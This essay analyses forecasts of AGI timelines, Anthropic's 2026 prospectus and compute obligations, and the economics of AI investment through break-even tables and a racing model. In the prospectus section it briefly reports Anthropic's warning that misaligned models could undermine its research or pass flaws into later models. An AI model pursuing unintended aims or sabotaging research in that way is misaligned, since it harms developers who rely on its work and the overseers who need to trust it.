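Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, has barely changed his forecast for AGI in fifteen years. At the end of 2011 he published a probability distribution for its arrival with a mean of 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026). Hassabis has moved his date forward by at least a year, and his standard for AGI is more demanding. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that he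 has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Altman said in 2025 that AGI was not a very useful term, and he now talks more about superintelligence and specific milestones. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (3,000 days is a little over eight years). In October 2025 he set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026 he said in a speech in New Delhi that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

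Amodei now forecasts more capable AI than he did in 2023, but he still says it could arrive in about the same number of years. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described "powerful AI" that outperforms Nobel laureates and works alone for days or weeks, and said it could possibly arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he wrote that it might be one to two years away. Each time he said it could take much longer.

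Musk's record is the weakest, and his predicted date has moved later with each forecast. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one person in 2025 or 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said it would arrive by the end of 2026 or 2027.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. US law requires this prospectus before a company first sells shares to the public. It was written for anyone who might buy a share, a far wider group than the venture investors of 2023. By mid-November the company was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand pushed the final price to $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO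 at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

On the cover, Anthropic gave buyers a warning that faintly resembles OpenAI's "donation" language. It said that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders therefore cannot assume it will always choose the most profitable course.

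Anthropic wrote that its ability to build and run frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute," as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, reports that the S-1 uses the word "compute" more than 580 times and that the company spent about $9.7 billion on compute for model research and development in the first half of 2026. The quoted sentence tells investors that Anthropic cannot improve its models without more compute. This is a modest claim about scaling, because it doesn't include an estimate of how much more compute will improve the models or what customers will pay for the improvement.

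The difference matters because Anthropic has already committed to large payments, which totaled about $895 billion as of the November 2 amendment, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Forlini notes that some of the contracts last up to 20 years. If progress stalls, Anthropic will still owe the money, while rivals catch up and push prices down. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* describes three paths that Anthropic laid out in a paper published in June. On the first, progress slows before AI can direct its own development. On the second, AI does most of the execution while people keep strategic judgment. On the third, AI designs its own successors, limited only by energy and computing capacity. Anthropic thought the second path most likely in the near term and reported no sign of its models'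 abilities leveling off.

The last path would make compute more valuable than it is today, since chips could then do the work of researchers. Anthropic's statements about it grew stronger over the course of 2026:

- In May its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).
- In August the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).
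- In the October prospectus it wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research," as quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
- On November 2 it added that it "may imminently meet" the definition in its own safety policy of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," as Rijo reports.
- On November 10 it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

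The last two statements are therefore partly forecasts. METR offered some outside evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so investors cannot check the estimate.

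Anthropic described AI's role in its research as both a strength and a danger. It warned that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine the research or carry flaws into the training of later models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. If that reading is right, buyers of the shares were betting on something close to AGI, even if they thought they were buying a fast-growing software company.

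### Prospectuses and interviews

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement or omission in its registration statement. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. Someone who bought shares because of a false statement on a podcast has a harder case, since a different rule requires proof of intent or recklessness.

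The State of AI, a news site, argues that this makes the prospectus more credible than Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI, which did the company little harm and helped set it apart from competitors. The argument is stronger for past revenue, which a court can check against the accounts, than for forecasts. A forecast is an opinion, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out wrong. A company can still be liable for leaving out facts that undercut the opinion.

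Liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because buyers sue over omitted risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In a list of warnings that long, a sentence about what "may" happen is weak evidence that the company expects it. The November statements about faster research are stronger evidence, because Anthropic based them on its own estimates and expectations, and it would be making a false statement of fact if it had no such estimates or expectations.

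Amodei has been more specific in essays than when selling shares. Inquisitr reports that he said in the video for prospective buyers, "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles." The quote includes no date, whereas ten months earlier he had written in an essay that powerful AI might be one to two years away.

### Do leaders shorten their timelines to raise money?

Critics often accuse AI leaders of using claims about AI's future to promote their companies. Tom's Hardware asked whether Anthropic's June paper on self-improving AI was marketing, and read it as a veiled argument for buying more compute. Leaders do have a financial motive. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, five months after Musk's forecast in Davos.

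A financial motive for making a claim weakens the claim as evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI is near. A leader with nothing to sell would say that AGI is near 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that leader say so should raise the forecaster's estimate to 75%. A leader who is raising money might say it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, in which case the estimate should rise only to 50%.

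The charge would be much stronger if a leader had told investors one date for AGI and colleagues a later one, but private messages show exaggeration about money instead. In November 2015, Musk emailed OpenAI's founders and urged them to announce "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. They announced $1 billion in funding commitments, and the nonprofit collected far less. OpenAI published the email in 2024 in response to a lawsuit by Musk. The need for enormous sums also came up in private. In 2018, Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

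The history of the dates doesn't fit the charge very well either. Legg was raising money for DeepMind in 2011, but he kept the same date after Google bought the company in 2014 and it no longer needed outside investors. Hassabis, who also works for Google, has recently moved his date forward. Both still have to compete for chips inside Google, so they aren't entirely free of the motive. Musk made his first very short forecast three years before he founded xAI. The charge fits his later statements better, because he kept promising AGI within a year or two even when his earlier deadlines had passed or were about to.

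METR's review found that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. This counts against the critics, because a company trying to impress investors would overstate the effect. But Anthropic had a reason to be cautious, since a higher figure could have triggered extra requirements under its own safety policy.

Anthropic's calls for restraint are harder to interpret. In June it argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, Scientific American reported. A company that cared only about raising money would have little reason to suggest that. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and an offer with that condition does not bind Anthropic until rivals accept it. In 2023 Anthropic had pledged not to train more capable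 models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. The newsletter Memorandum reports that in February 2026 the company replaced that pledge with a plan to pause only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. This suggests that competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, though it is weak evidence about whether the company believes the dates it gives for AGI.

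Amodei's early caution in buying compute suggests that he took the possibility of delay more seriously than the dates in the headlines imply. In February 2026 he told Patel that he could not buy as much compute as his own expectations seemed to justify, because the bill could bankrupt Anthropic if revenue arrived even a year later than planned. The company then ran short of compute. Rijo reports that in the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Its commitments have since grown enormously, although much of the money at risk belongs to outside investors. Amodei's caution does not show that he privately expected AGI later than he said, since customers may be slow to pay for a technology that arrives on time.

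## What return does automating labor promise?

Anthropic told investors in 2023 that its models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. A rough estimate of what that would earn takes one multiplication:

annual profit = world labor income × share automated × price charged per dollar of wages replaced × profit margin

The investor then multiplies the estimated profit by the probability of earning it and discounts the result for the wait. The estimated profit is enormous under almost any assumptions, so whether it justifies buying chips in 2026 depends mostly on how likely it is and how soon it would come.

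### The world's labor income

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. Labor received 52.6% of output, or about $62 trillion, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. Besides wages, this share includes employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). It therefore includes part of the income of a farmer who works her own land, although no employer could save money by replacing her.

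At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the same calculation gives about $111 trillion. Market exchange rates are the better choice here, because AI companies pay for their chips in dollars and need to earn that money back in dollars.

Other people in the industry use similar figures. Patel put world wages at about $50 trillion a year when he interviewed Amodei in February 2026. Fortune reported that the startup Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, advertised a market of about $60 trillion, including $18 trillion in the US. (One of its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, led the correction of the Chinchilla scaling law.) The example below uses $55 trillion.

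If AI automates 10% of this work, it replaces $5.5 trillion of labor income. Customers will pay less than the full wage, because they have to reorganize the work and check the results, and because they can buy from competing AI companies. If customers pay 30 cents per dollar of wages replaced, AI companies take in $1.65 trillion a year, about 24 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026. With a 50% margin, they keep $825 billion after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the equipment, which the investor counts separately.

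### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX gave prospective shareholders a much larger number, estimating its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale. It first filed the estimate in May. An addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the estimate, or 93%.

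SpaceX published the parts of the total but only outlined its method. In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the financial newsletter capefearadvisors tried to reconstruct each part from the sources SpaceX cited.

| Part of the market | $ billions | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | 22,700 | An estimate of the world's digital economy |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 | Number of AI chips × hours in use × rental price |
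| Consumer AI subscriptions | 760 | 5.5 billion people × about $12 a month |
| Digital advertising | 600 | Current worldwide spending |
| Satellite internet and mobile service | 1,600 | Households and phones × a monthly fee |
| Space | 370 | A market research report |

The newsletter estimated the AI infrastructure market from a projection of 235 gigawatts of data-center demand in 2030. It assumed that AI would use 70% of this power and that each chip would need 1.3 kilowatts, which implies about 127 million chips. If each chip rents for $3.33 an hour and is in use 80% of the time, total revenue would be $2.95 trillion a year, close to SpaceX's figure. But $3.33 was the price in 2025, down from about $8 in early 2023. If the price halves again by 2030, this part of the market would be half as large as estimated.

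The largest part, $22.7 trillion, is probably an estimate of the digital economy rather than of labor. It matches a figure from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, that includes online retail, digital banking and telecommunications. If a shop spends a dollar on AI to sell a $500 bicycle online, the whole $500 could count toward such a total. The link between the two figures is capefearadvisors' inference, but SpaceX wrote that it excluded China and Russia, whereas the matching figure covers the whole world. Either SpaceX did not apply the exclusion to this part, or it got the number some other way.

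The parts also overlap. A business that pays for an AI application indirectly pays for the chips that run it, so adding spending on applications to spending on infrastructure counts some of the same dollars twice.

Even with a carefully measured addressable market, a revenue forecast needs a date, the company's share of the market and the price customers will pay once rivals compete. SpaceX's estimate includes none of these, and the company warned in the same prospectus that its market estimates "may prove to be inaccurate." Its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. If that business won 1% of the $26.5 trillion market by 2035 and kept a fifth of the revenue as profit, it would earn $53 billion that year. An investor who requires a 15% annual return would value that profit at about $15 billion in 2026.

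### Masayoshi Son's half-year payback

Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. At a conference in Tokyo in December 2025, he argued that AI investment was not a bubble. He expected superintelligence and AI-controlled robots to produce at least 10% of world GDP in the long run, or about $20 trillion a year. At that rate, $10 trillion of total investment would pay for itself in half a year.

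Son's GDP figure is reasonable. The IMF projects world output of $158 trillion in 2031, and at the same growth rate output would reach $200 trillion around 2036. But the payback period leaves out running costs and the years investors wait for income. Suppose investors spend $1 trillion a year for ten years, income starts in year 11, and half of that income is profit. An investor who requires 15% a year would need about two and a half years of income to recover the investment and earn that return.

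That would still be an excellent return, so Son's conclusion holds after these corrections if the 10% is right. But 10% is a very large share of world output. The $1.65 trillion of revenue in the example above is only 1.4%.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose investors buy $755 billion of equipment, which is Wachter and Wachter's forecast of the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. The equipment lasts four years, and investors require a 15% annual return on it. If AI automates 10% of labor, the equipment earns the full $825 billion a year, and otherwise it earns nothing.

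At a 15% discount rate, a profit of $825 billion is worth $717 billion today if it arrives in one year, $624 billion in two, $542 billion in three and $472 billion in four. The total is $2,355 billion. Investors break even when the probability of automation times this total equals the equipment's $755 billion cost, which requires a probability of about 32%.

| Automation income starts in | Years of income | Value today, $ billions | Break-even probability |
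|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4 | 2,355 | 32% |
| Year 2 | 3 | 1,638 | 46% |
| Year 3 | 2 | 1,014 | 74% |
| Year 4 | 1 | 472 | Cannot break even |
| Year 5 or later | 0 | 0 | Cannot break even |

A two-year delay more than doubles the required probability, mostly because the equipment wears out in the meantime and partly because of discounting. If automation starts after year four, this equipment earns nothing from it, even if automation is certain and lasts for centuries. Investors would have to buy new equipment to profit from it.

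An actual investor is unsure of the date and has to average over the rows of the table:

expected value = sum over start years of (probability of that start year × value today)

An investor might assign a 10% chance to the income starting in year 1, 10% to year 2, 15% to year 3, 15% to year 4, and 50% to later or never. The equipment would be worth $622 billion to this investor, $133 billion less than it costs. If every date were one year later, the value would drop to $336 billion, a loss of almost half of the expected income.

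Only the next four years matter in this calculation. Two investors can agree that automation has an even chance of arriving by 2035 and still disagree about buying chips in 2026, if one thinks it might come in 2028 and the other rules that out. The median date forecasters usually quote is therefore a poor guide to what an investor should pay for chips.

### What the example omits

The example leaves out the income that AI already earns. If the equipment makes $150 billion a year from ordinary customers whether or not automation arrives, that income is worth $428 billion today and leaves $327 billion to recover from automation. The break-even probability then drops from 32% to 14% if automation starts at once, and from 74% to 32% if it starts in year three. An investor with enough ordinary customers can therefore spend heavily while thinking that near-term automation is unlikely.

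Another omission, by contrast, makes the return look too high. The example credits all of the automation income to one year's equipment, but companies buy new chips every year. If four equal annual purchases share the $825 billion, each gets $206 billion a year. The equipment would then lose money even if automation were certain to start immediately.

In the example, automation also happens all at once. Customers would probably adopt it over several years, so the first year's income would be well below $825 billion. Some equipment lasts longer than four years, and buildings last much longer. AI can also earn money by making workers more productive, without replacing any of them. Finally, the example doesn't establish that $755 billion of chips could do a tenth of the world's work. If it takes far more chips, the cost would be higher for the same income.

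### Buying compute a year too early

Amodei described the same problem for a company that buys compute. Patel asked him why, if a "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably only one to three years away, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could get. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure of how quickly it would bring in revenue. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after such an AI, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

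The calculation therefore also depends on when customers start using the AI. Suppose an AI able to do the work arrives in year one, as an optimist about AGI might predict. If customers take two more years to put it to use, the third row of the table applies and the investor needs a 74% chance of success.

Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. An order for 2027 that matched this trend would cost $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt.

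| Growth in Anthropic's revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about $17 billion in the autumn of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which falls between the fivefold and tenfold paths. A company that had ordered compute for the tenfold path would already have reason to worry.

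Buying too much compute is more dangerous for a developer than buying too little, because a shortage loses sales while an excess can bankrupt the company before the income arrives. This can make a company more cautious than its shareholders would like. A fund with small stakes in ten AI companies may be glad to see each take a risky bet, since one success can pay for several failures, but each company's managers depend on that company alone.

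Patel objected that, given $50 trillion of wages, even a three-year timeline seemed to call for $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered that the whole industry was heading in that direction. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling that amount each year, which would mean about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. At 30 cents per dollar of wages, AI would have to do between 18% and 27% of the world's paid work just to cover that cost.

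### Competition and prices

The 30-cent price and 50% margin imply running costs of 15 cents per dollar of wages replaced. If competition pushes the price down by a third, to 20 cents, profit falls by two-thirds, from 15 cents to 5, or from $825 billion a year to $275 billion. The break-even probability if income starts immediately then rises from 32% to 96%.

Amodei expects the price to stay above cost because only a few companies can afford to build the best models. He referred to the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the market sets the price. The model suits an industry that has to order its data centers in advance. Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at a full dollar per dollar of wages. With running costs of 15 cents and n equal firms, the price in dollars is

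price = (1 + 0.15n) / (n + 1)

The price would be 58 cents with one firm, 36 cents with three and 23 cents with ten. The 30-cent price in the example corresponds to about five firms.

Investors do much worse under other assumptions. If the models are interchangeable and the companies have spare chips, two firms are enough to drive the price down to 15 cents, because each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less. Amodei replied that models differ. He conceded that the leading companies were losing money but attributed the losses to rapid growth. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion, but meanwhile the company is spending $10 billion to train its successor. Patel pointed out that a developer can't skip the successor, because without the best model it would soon lose its margins.

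Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have often caught up with leading developers' models within a year, making it harder for a few developers to keep prices high. If a developer earns $825 billion in the first year and an open model then eliminates its margin, that income is worth $717 billion today. This would not cover the $755 billion cost of the equipment, even if automation were certain.

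Whoever owns the equipment may do better than the developer, because customers still need chips to run a free model. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI models but has also agreed to sell it computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, as capefearadvisors reports. When chips are scarce, their owners can take much of the value of automation in rent. Rental prices have fallen since 2023, which suggests that owners can't count on scarcity for long, although Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute in 2026.

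Automation could also lower the wages that set the price of AI. Epoch AI, a research group, discusses this with a standard economic formula:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In the production function Y = A·L^a·K^b, Y is output, A is technology, L is labor, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and the exponents a and b add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labor, so it is proportional to L^(a−1) when technology and capital stay fixed. Suppose a is 0.6. If AI adds 10% to the supply of labor, wages fall by only about 4%. If AGI multiplies the supply by ten, wages fall by 60%. An AI that still charges 30% of the going wage would then earn 12 cents for work that pays a dollar today, less than its running costs. More capital and better technology would push wages back up, and AGI might well bring both. But it's a mistake to value full automation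 at 100% of today's labor income.

### Taxes and the value of shares after AGI

An ordinary tax on profits may not change the break-even probability, because US companies can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. If a company has enough other profit to use the deduction, a 21% tax lowers the cost of the equipment and the income from it by the same proportion, so the probability stays at 32%.

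However, a special 50% tax on AI income, with no deduction for equipment, would double the break-even probability to 64%. Governments would have a motive for such a tax, since they raise much of their revenue from wages. Altman proposed something similar in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, for distribution to citizens. After 20 years, existing shareholders would have about 60% of their original stake left.

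Investors also have to consider how much a dollar would be worth to them after AGI. OpenAI raised an early version of this doubt when it warned its first backers about the role of money in a post-AGI world. If AGI makes goods so cheap, or an investor's other assets so valuable, that an extra dollar is only half as useful as it is today, the break-even probability again doubles to 64%. For someone who expects to lose a job to AI, an extra dollar could instead be more useful after AGI. Shares in AI companies would pay off just when wages stopped, so they would be worth buying as insurance even at a poor expected return. This assumes that courts still enforce shareholders' rights and that the companies still pay their shareholders.

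### How much revenue does the industry need?

In 2025, JPMorgan and the consulting firm Bain estimated how much revenue the investment in AI would require. In September, Bain put the figure at $2 trillion a year by 2030. It estimated that AI companies would fall $800 billion short, even if customers spent their savings from AI on more AI. In November, JPMorgan's analysts calculated that the industry would need about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investment they expected through 2030. They compared this to about $35 a month from every iPhone user.

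The estimates differ threefold because JPMorgan started from a required return, while Bain started from expected spending. Bain expected the industry to need about $500 billion a year of capital expenditure, and assumed that revenue had to be about four times that, as in the established cloud business. The lifespan of the equipment can make as large a difference. An investor who puts in $100 and wants a 10% annual return needs $10 a year if the equipment lasts forever, but $31.50 a year if it wears out after four years, because the income must also repay the $100.

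Both estimates are out of date, since the five hyperscalers alone are spending about $755 billion in 2026. The table applies Bain's ratio to that amount. It also shows the requirement from the break-even example, assuming that investors buy $755 billion of equipment every year and have four years' worth in use. The last column converts each figure into the share of world labor that AI would have to automate if its only revenue were 30 cents per dollar of wages replaced.

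| Basis | Revenue needed per year, $ billions | Share of labor automated |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2025 | 650 | 4% |
| Bain, 2025 | 2,000 | 12% |
| Break-even example, with four years' equipment in use | 2,116 | 13% |
| Bain's ratio applied to 2026 spending | 3,020 | 18% |

An investor who accepts JPMorgan's figure can expect a return without believing in AGI, because software that does 4% of the world's paid work could be quite narrow, and subscriptions and advertising would supply part of the required revenue. The higher figures are harder to reach with today's products, but they are still far below what AGI could earn. Even a correct forecast that AI will earn $3 trillion a year would therefore not establish when AGI will arrive.

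## Why do the largest spenders say they spend?

Sarma and colleagues treat AI investment as a set of informed bets, but people who invest in AI aren't always betting on AGI. The table gives the strongest version of each of four explanations for the boom.

| Explanation | Strongest form | What would favor it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in AGI | Even a modest chance of automating much of the world's work is worth more than today's whole AI market | Companies cut budgets when AGI looks further off, although sales hold up |
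| Revenue and orders | Customers buy computing capacity as fast as companies can install it | Each company's spending follows its own orders and falls when customers cancel |
| Fear of rivals | A company that falls behind could lose its existing business as well as the new one | Companies raise budgets after a rival does, with no change in their own demand |
| Imitation or cheap capital | Managers with spare cash take less personal risk by copying their peers | Spending stops when money gets expensive, although orders and AI progress don't change |

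### What hyperscalers tell shareholders

The four largest hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Their executives mostly justify the spending by pointing to demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in January that customers had already contracted for many of the chips the company was buying, for most of the chips' useful lives. Nadella has dismissed AGI as a goal. He told Patel in February 2025 that companies announcing an AGI milestone were doing "nonsensical benchmark hacking," and that the real test was much faster economic growth.

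Shareholders worry about overspending, so managers have a reason to talk about customers even if they privately think a lot about AGI. If they don't mention AGI on an earnings call, that is weak evidence that they don't expect it.

Meta's spending suggests that orders from cloud customers are not the main cause of the boom. Meta is the only one of the four without a cloud business, as the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) points out, yet it expects to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. Evans puts the 2026 figure at well over half of Meta's expected revenue. Meta does make money by using AI to choose better advertisements, so ordinary revenue may still explain part of the increase.

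Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October 2025 that Meta would have the computing power ready if superintelligence arrived early, and would use the extra capacity in its existing business if it took longer. In the worst case, he said, Meta would stop building for a while and grow into the capacity it had. He told shareholders in May 2026 that Meta could also resell capacity it didn't need. Evans objects that if AI needs less capacity than companies expected, Meta's competitors will be selling spare capacity too, so the price would be lowest just when Meta had to sell.

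Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. Shareholders who think he is overspending can sell their shares but can't overrule him, so his personal belief in superintelligence can influence a budget of around $140 billion.

### Anthropic's revenue

The case for revenue as the main explanation for spending is strongest at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. In the last quarter of 2025 it had earned less than 70 cents per dollar, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim, common in 2025, that customers would never pay enough for AI. However, Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

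But most of Anthropic's computing doesn't serve customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models. (These categories probably cover more than the $5.6 billion does, since otherwise compute costs would have fallen between the first and second quarters.) Today's customers help pay for that research, but Anthropic must be doing it because it expects something of its future models, whether that is AGI, a better coding tool or just keeping up with OpenAI.

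Customers can also leave, since many of their contracts let them cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign for several years. Evans attributes the surge in demand to coding alone and describes finance chiefs who were shocked by the bills. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by spring, while Salesforce increased its own tenfold.

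### How much does Anthropic owe?

Published totals of what Anthropic has promised to pay for compute range from $276 billion to $901 billion. The lowest is from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the highest is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total, $ billions | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
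| 276 | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity | Sean |
| 441 | The 70% of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| 475 | Cloud purchases from its main partners | Kahn |
| 542–567 | $417 billion of capacity starting in 2026–27 and $125–150 billion starting in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| 630 | All seven large contracts | Tully |
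| 750 | Cloud purchases plus leased chips, at the upper end | Kahn |
| 901 | All purchase and lease obligations through 2045 | EconoTimes |

All of these totals can be right. The lower ones leave out some suppliers, leases or cancelable contracts. The highest covers the widest category, including a few obligations unrelated to computing, and comes from a later filing. The date matters because Anthropic began signing leases for its own data centers only around the end of September. Forlini puts the rent on those at $125.2 billion over five years. The totals overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments more than once.

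The payment dates are a better guide than the total to whether revenue can cover the bill. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion it would earn in a year at the autumn's rate. To keep earning $2.07 per dollar of compute, it would need about $146 billion of revenue over those months, a little more than double that rate. That is plausible without AGI, given that its first-half revenue had just grown fourteenfold in a year. But about half of the $901 billion falls due after 2030, and today's sales are little help in judging whether Anthropic can pay that part.

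Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If the company still plans this way, its managers think they could afford these contracts even with disappointing sales, and their central forecast must be far above that scenario.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft count Anthropic's purchase commitments as signed orders. All three have also invested in Anthropic, so they have helped to fund their own customer. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of future business that Microsoft had under contract at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI can pay only if their revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep giving them money. A cloud manager who cites signed orders as the reason for spending may therefore be relying on an AI developer's opinion about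 AGI, even if the manager has none.

### The danger of spending too little

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing." In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little was the greater risk. He argued that if Meta planned for superintelligence in five years and it arrived in three, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history.

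The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied this kind of competition in 1980. They showed that when firms race for an invention and the winner takes the whole prize, the firms can invest more than is worthwhile for them collectively. Each firm counts its full chance of winning as a gain, although part of that chance comes from reducing its rivals' chances.

In a simplified example, the prize is worth $1,000 billion. Each research lab costs $200 billion and has a 50% chance of success, independent of the others. If several labs succeed, one of them wins the prize by luck.

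| Labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected prize per lab, $ billions | Expected prize added by the last lab, $ billions | Expected profit of all labs together, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| 2 | 75% | 375 | 250 | 350 |
| 3 | 88% | 292 | 125 | 275 |
| 4 | 94% | 234 | 63 | 138 |
| 5 | 97% | 194 | 31 | −31 |

The group does best with two labs, but a third and fourth also enter because each expects to win more than the $200 billion it spends. The fourth expects to win $234 billion, but only $63 billion of that is new, and the rest would otherwise go to the first three. A fifth lab stays out because it would expect to lose money. The four labs together spend twice what is best for the group, even though every manager has calculated correctly.

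Pichai's remark would be good advice for the fourth lab's manager but bad advice for an investor who owns shares in all four labs. Investors as a group bear the loss, but society may still gain because users keep much of the value of an invention. The result also depends on there being a prize that one firm can keep. Anthropic promised investors such a prize in 2023, but its rivals have kept up so far.

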